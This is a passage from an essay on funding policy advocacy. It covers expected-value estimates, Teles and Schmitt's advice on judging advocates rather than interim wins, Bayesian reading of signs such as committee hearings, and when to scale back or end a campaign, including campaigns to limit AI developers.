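| Added chance of success | 167 | 6,167 |
| Share of the problem solved | 500 | 3,500 |
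| Chance of arriving in time | 885 | 2,500 |
| Expected persistence | 700 | 2,700 |
| Expected backfire | 0 | 1,900 |

The estimate depends most on the added chance of success, and disagreement about that chance comes mostly from which of two models people use. Before refining the other figures, a funder should try to find out whether the campaign faces an opponent who will respond. The funder should also consider backfire, because a small chance of making the whole problem worse can cancel a larger chance of solving a small part of it.

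If the low, middle and high cases have chances of 25, 50 and 25 per cent, the expected result is about 8,300 healthy years. This is well above the middle case because nearly all of it comes from the high case. A funder who makes this grant is mostly betting that the high case is realistic, even though it needs every input to turn out well at once.

Kwa's range is a useful check on the middle case, in which doubling the money solves 0.015 per cent of the problem. The bottom of his range is about 1 per cent. The analyst may have been too pessimistic, or may have compared one narrow law with a very broad problem. Alternatively, the deadline and the opponent may make this problem an exception to Kwa's argument, which assumes that 1,000 times the resources would make real progress. That may be false if the money comes too late.

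### Judging a campaign before it wins or loses

Once the campaign is under way, the funder will want to check the estimate, but Teles and Schmitt doubt that anyone can do so by measuring individual projects. They compare the American campaigns for health-care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Both had years of preparation, a lot of money and broad coalitions. Congress passed the health-care law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor, and Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck.

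They are also wary of interim goals. Winning a state ballot measure may depend on local circumstances that don't exist elsewhere. Politicians may think a weak law has dealt with the problem, and an early victory can prompt opponents to organize. Failure can also be misleading. The campaign for an Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution fell short, but court decisions later achieved much of what its supporters wanted.

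They advise judging the advocates instead. Good advocates read the political situation well, change tactics when the old ones stop working, and have the trust of people who know the field. Even high staff turnover can be a good sign, if an organisation trains people whom others then hire. To assess all this, an evaluator has to stay close to the politics and talk to many people, nearly all of whom have a reason to mislead. Rivals for the same grants are too harsh, friends are too kind, and everybody exaggerates their own importance.

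This is sensible, but it gives a funder who has grown fond of a group a respectable reason to keep funding it. A more structured approach makes such favouritism easier to spot. *Assessing Advocacy*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a framework, meant to supplement expert judgement, that rates projects on nine conditions, including effective champions and favourable timing. If two evaluators rate a project separately, they can at least see where they disagree.

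Interim signs are still useful if they are much more common in campaigns that win than in those that lose. Suppose that 10 per cent of campaigns like this one eventually win, and that 80 per cent of the winners get a committee hearing in their second year, compared with 30 per cent of the losers. A campaign that gets a hearing then has a 23 per cent chance of winning, up from 10 per cent. If 90 per cent of winners and 80 per cent of losers get press coverage, a campaign that gets coverage has only an 11 per cent chance. Finding the real percentages would require studying failed campaigns as well as famous successes.

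A promising sign for limits on AI developers might be that a legislator who has taken the industry's money backs the bill, or that an agency hires its own testers. A company's support is a weaker sign, as the Illinois law showed.

### When to stop

A long period without results is weak evidence against a campaign that is waiting for a policy window. If a window has a 10 per cent chance of opening each year, the chance that none opens in five years is 59 per cent, however good the campaign is. Losing when a window is open is much stronger evidence. Suppose that a campaign with good prospects wins a quarter of its windows and a hopeless one never wins. If a funder initially thought the two equally likely, three straight losses should lower their estimate of the chance of good prospects from 50 to 30 per cent. So it makes more sense to count lost windows than years, as long as the funder decides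 beforehand what will count as a window.

Spending without success is also evidence that a campaign can't be won. Suppose, as before, that the threshold is between $1 million and $1 billion, but that there is also an even chance that no amount of money would win. After $100 million has been spent without success, the chance that the campaign can be won has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent. Doubling the spending again has a 7.5 per cent chance of working, compared with 5 per cent at the start, but it costs $100 million instead of $1 million. The campaign may not be hopeless, but each extra million adds about a 67th as much to the chance of success as it did at first, and the money could probably do more elsewhere.

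A funder can also cut a campaign back without closing it. Teles and Schmitt cite the sociologist Verta Taylor, who showed that the American women's movement survived long quiet periods and grew again when conditions improved. Employing two people who understand a draft bill and keep it up to date might cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year. That is cheap if a chance to pass the bill could come suddenly, and far cheaper than rebuilding the group after everyone has left.

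Some campaigns should end even if they are well run. If a campaign relies on engineers refusing to cooperate, and the company has already automated their jobs, more money for organising them won't help. The same is true if the deadline has passed, or if officials have started using the new powers against their critics. The funder and the campaigners will find it easier to act on such signs if they write them down at the start, before anyone's job depends on the campaign continuing.
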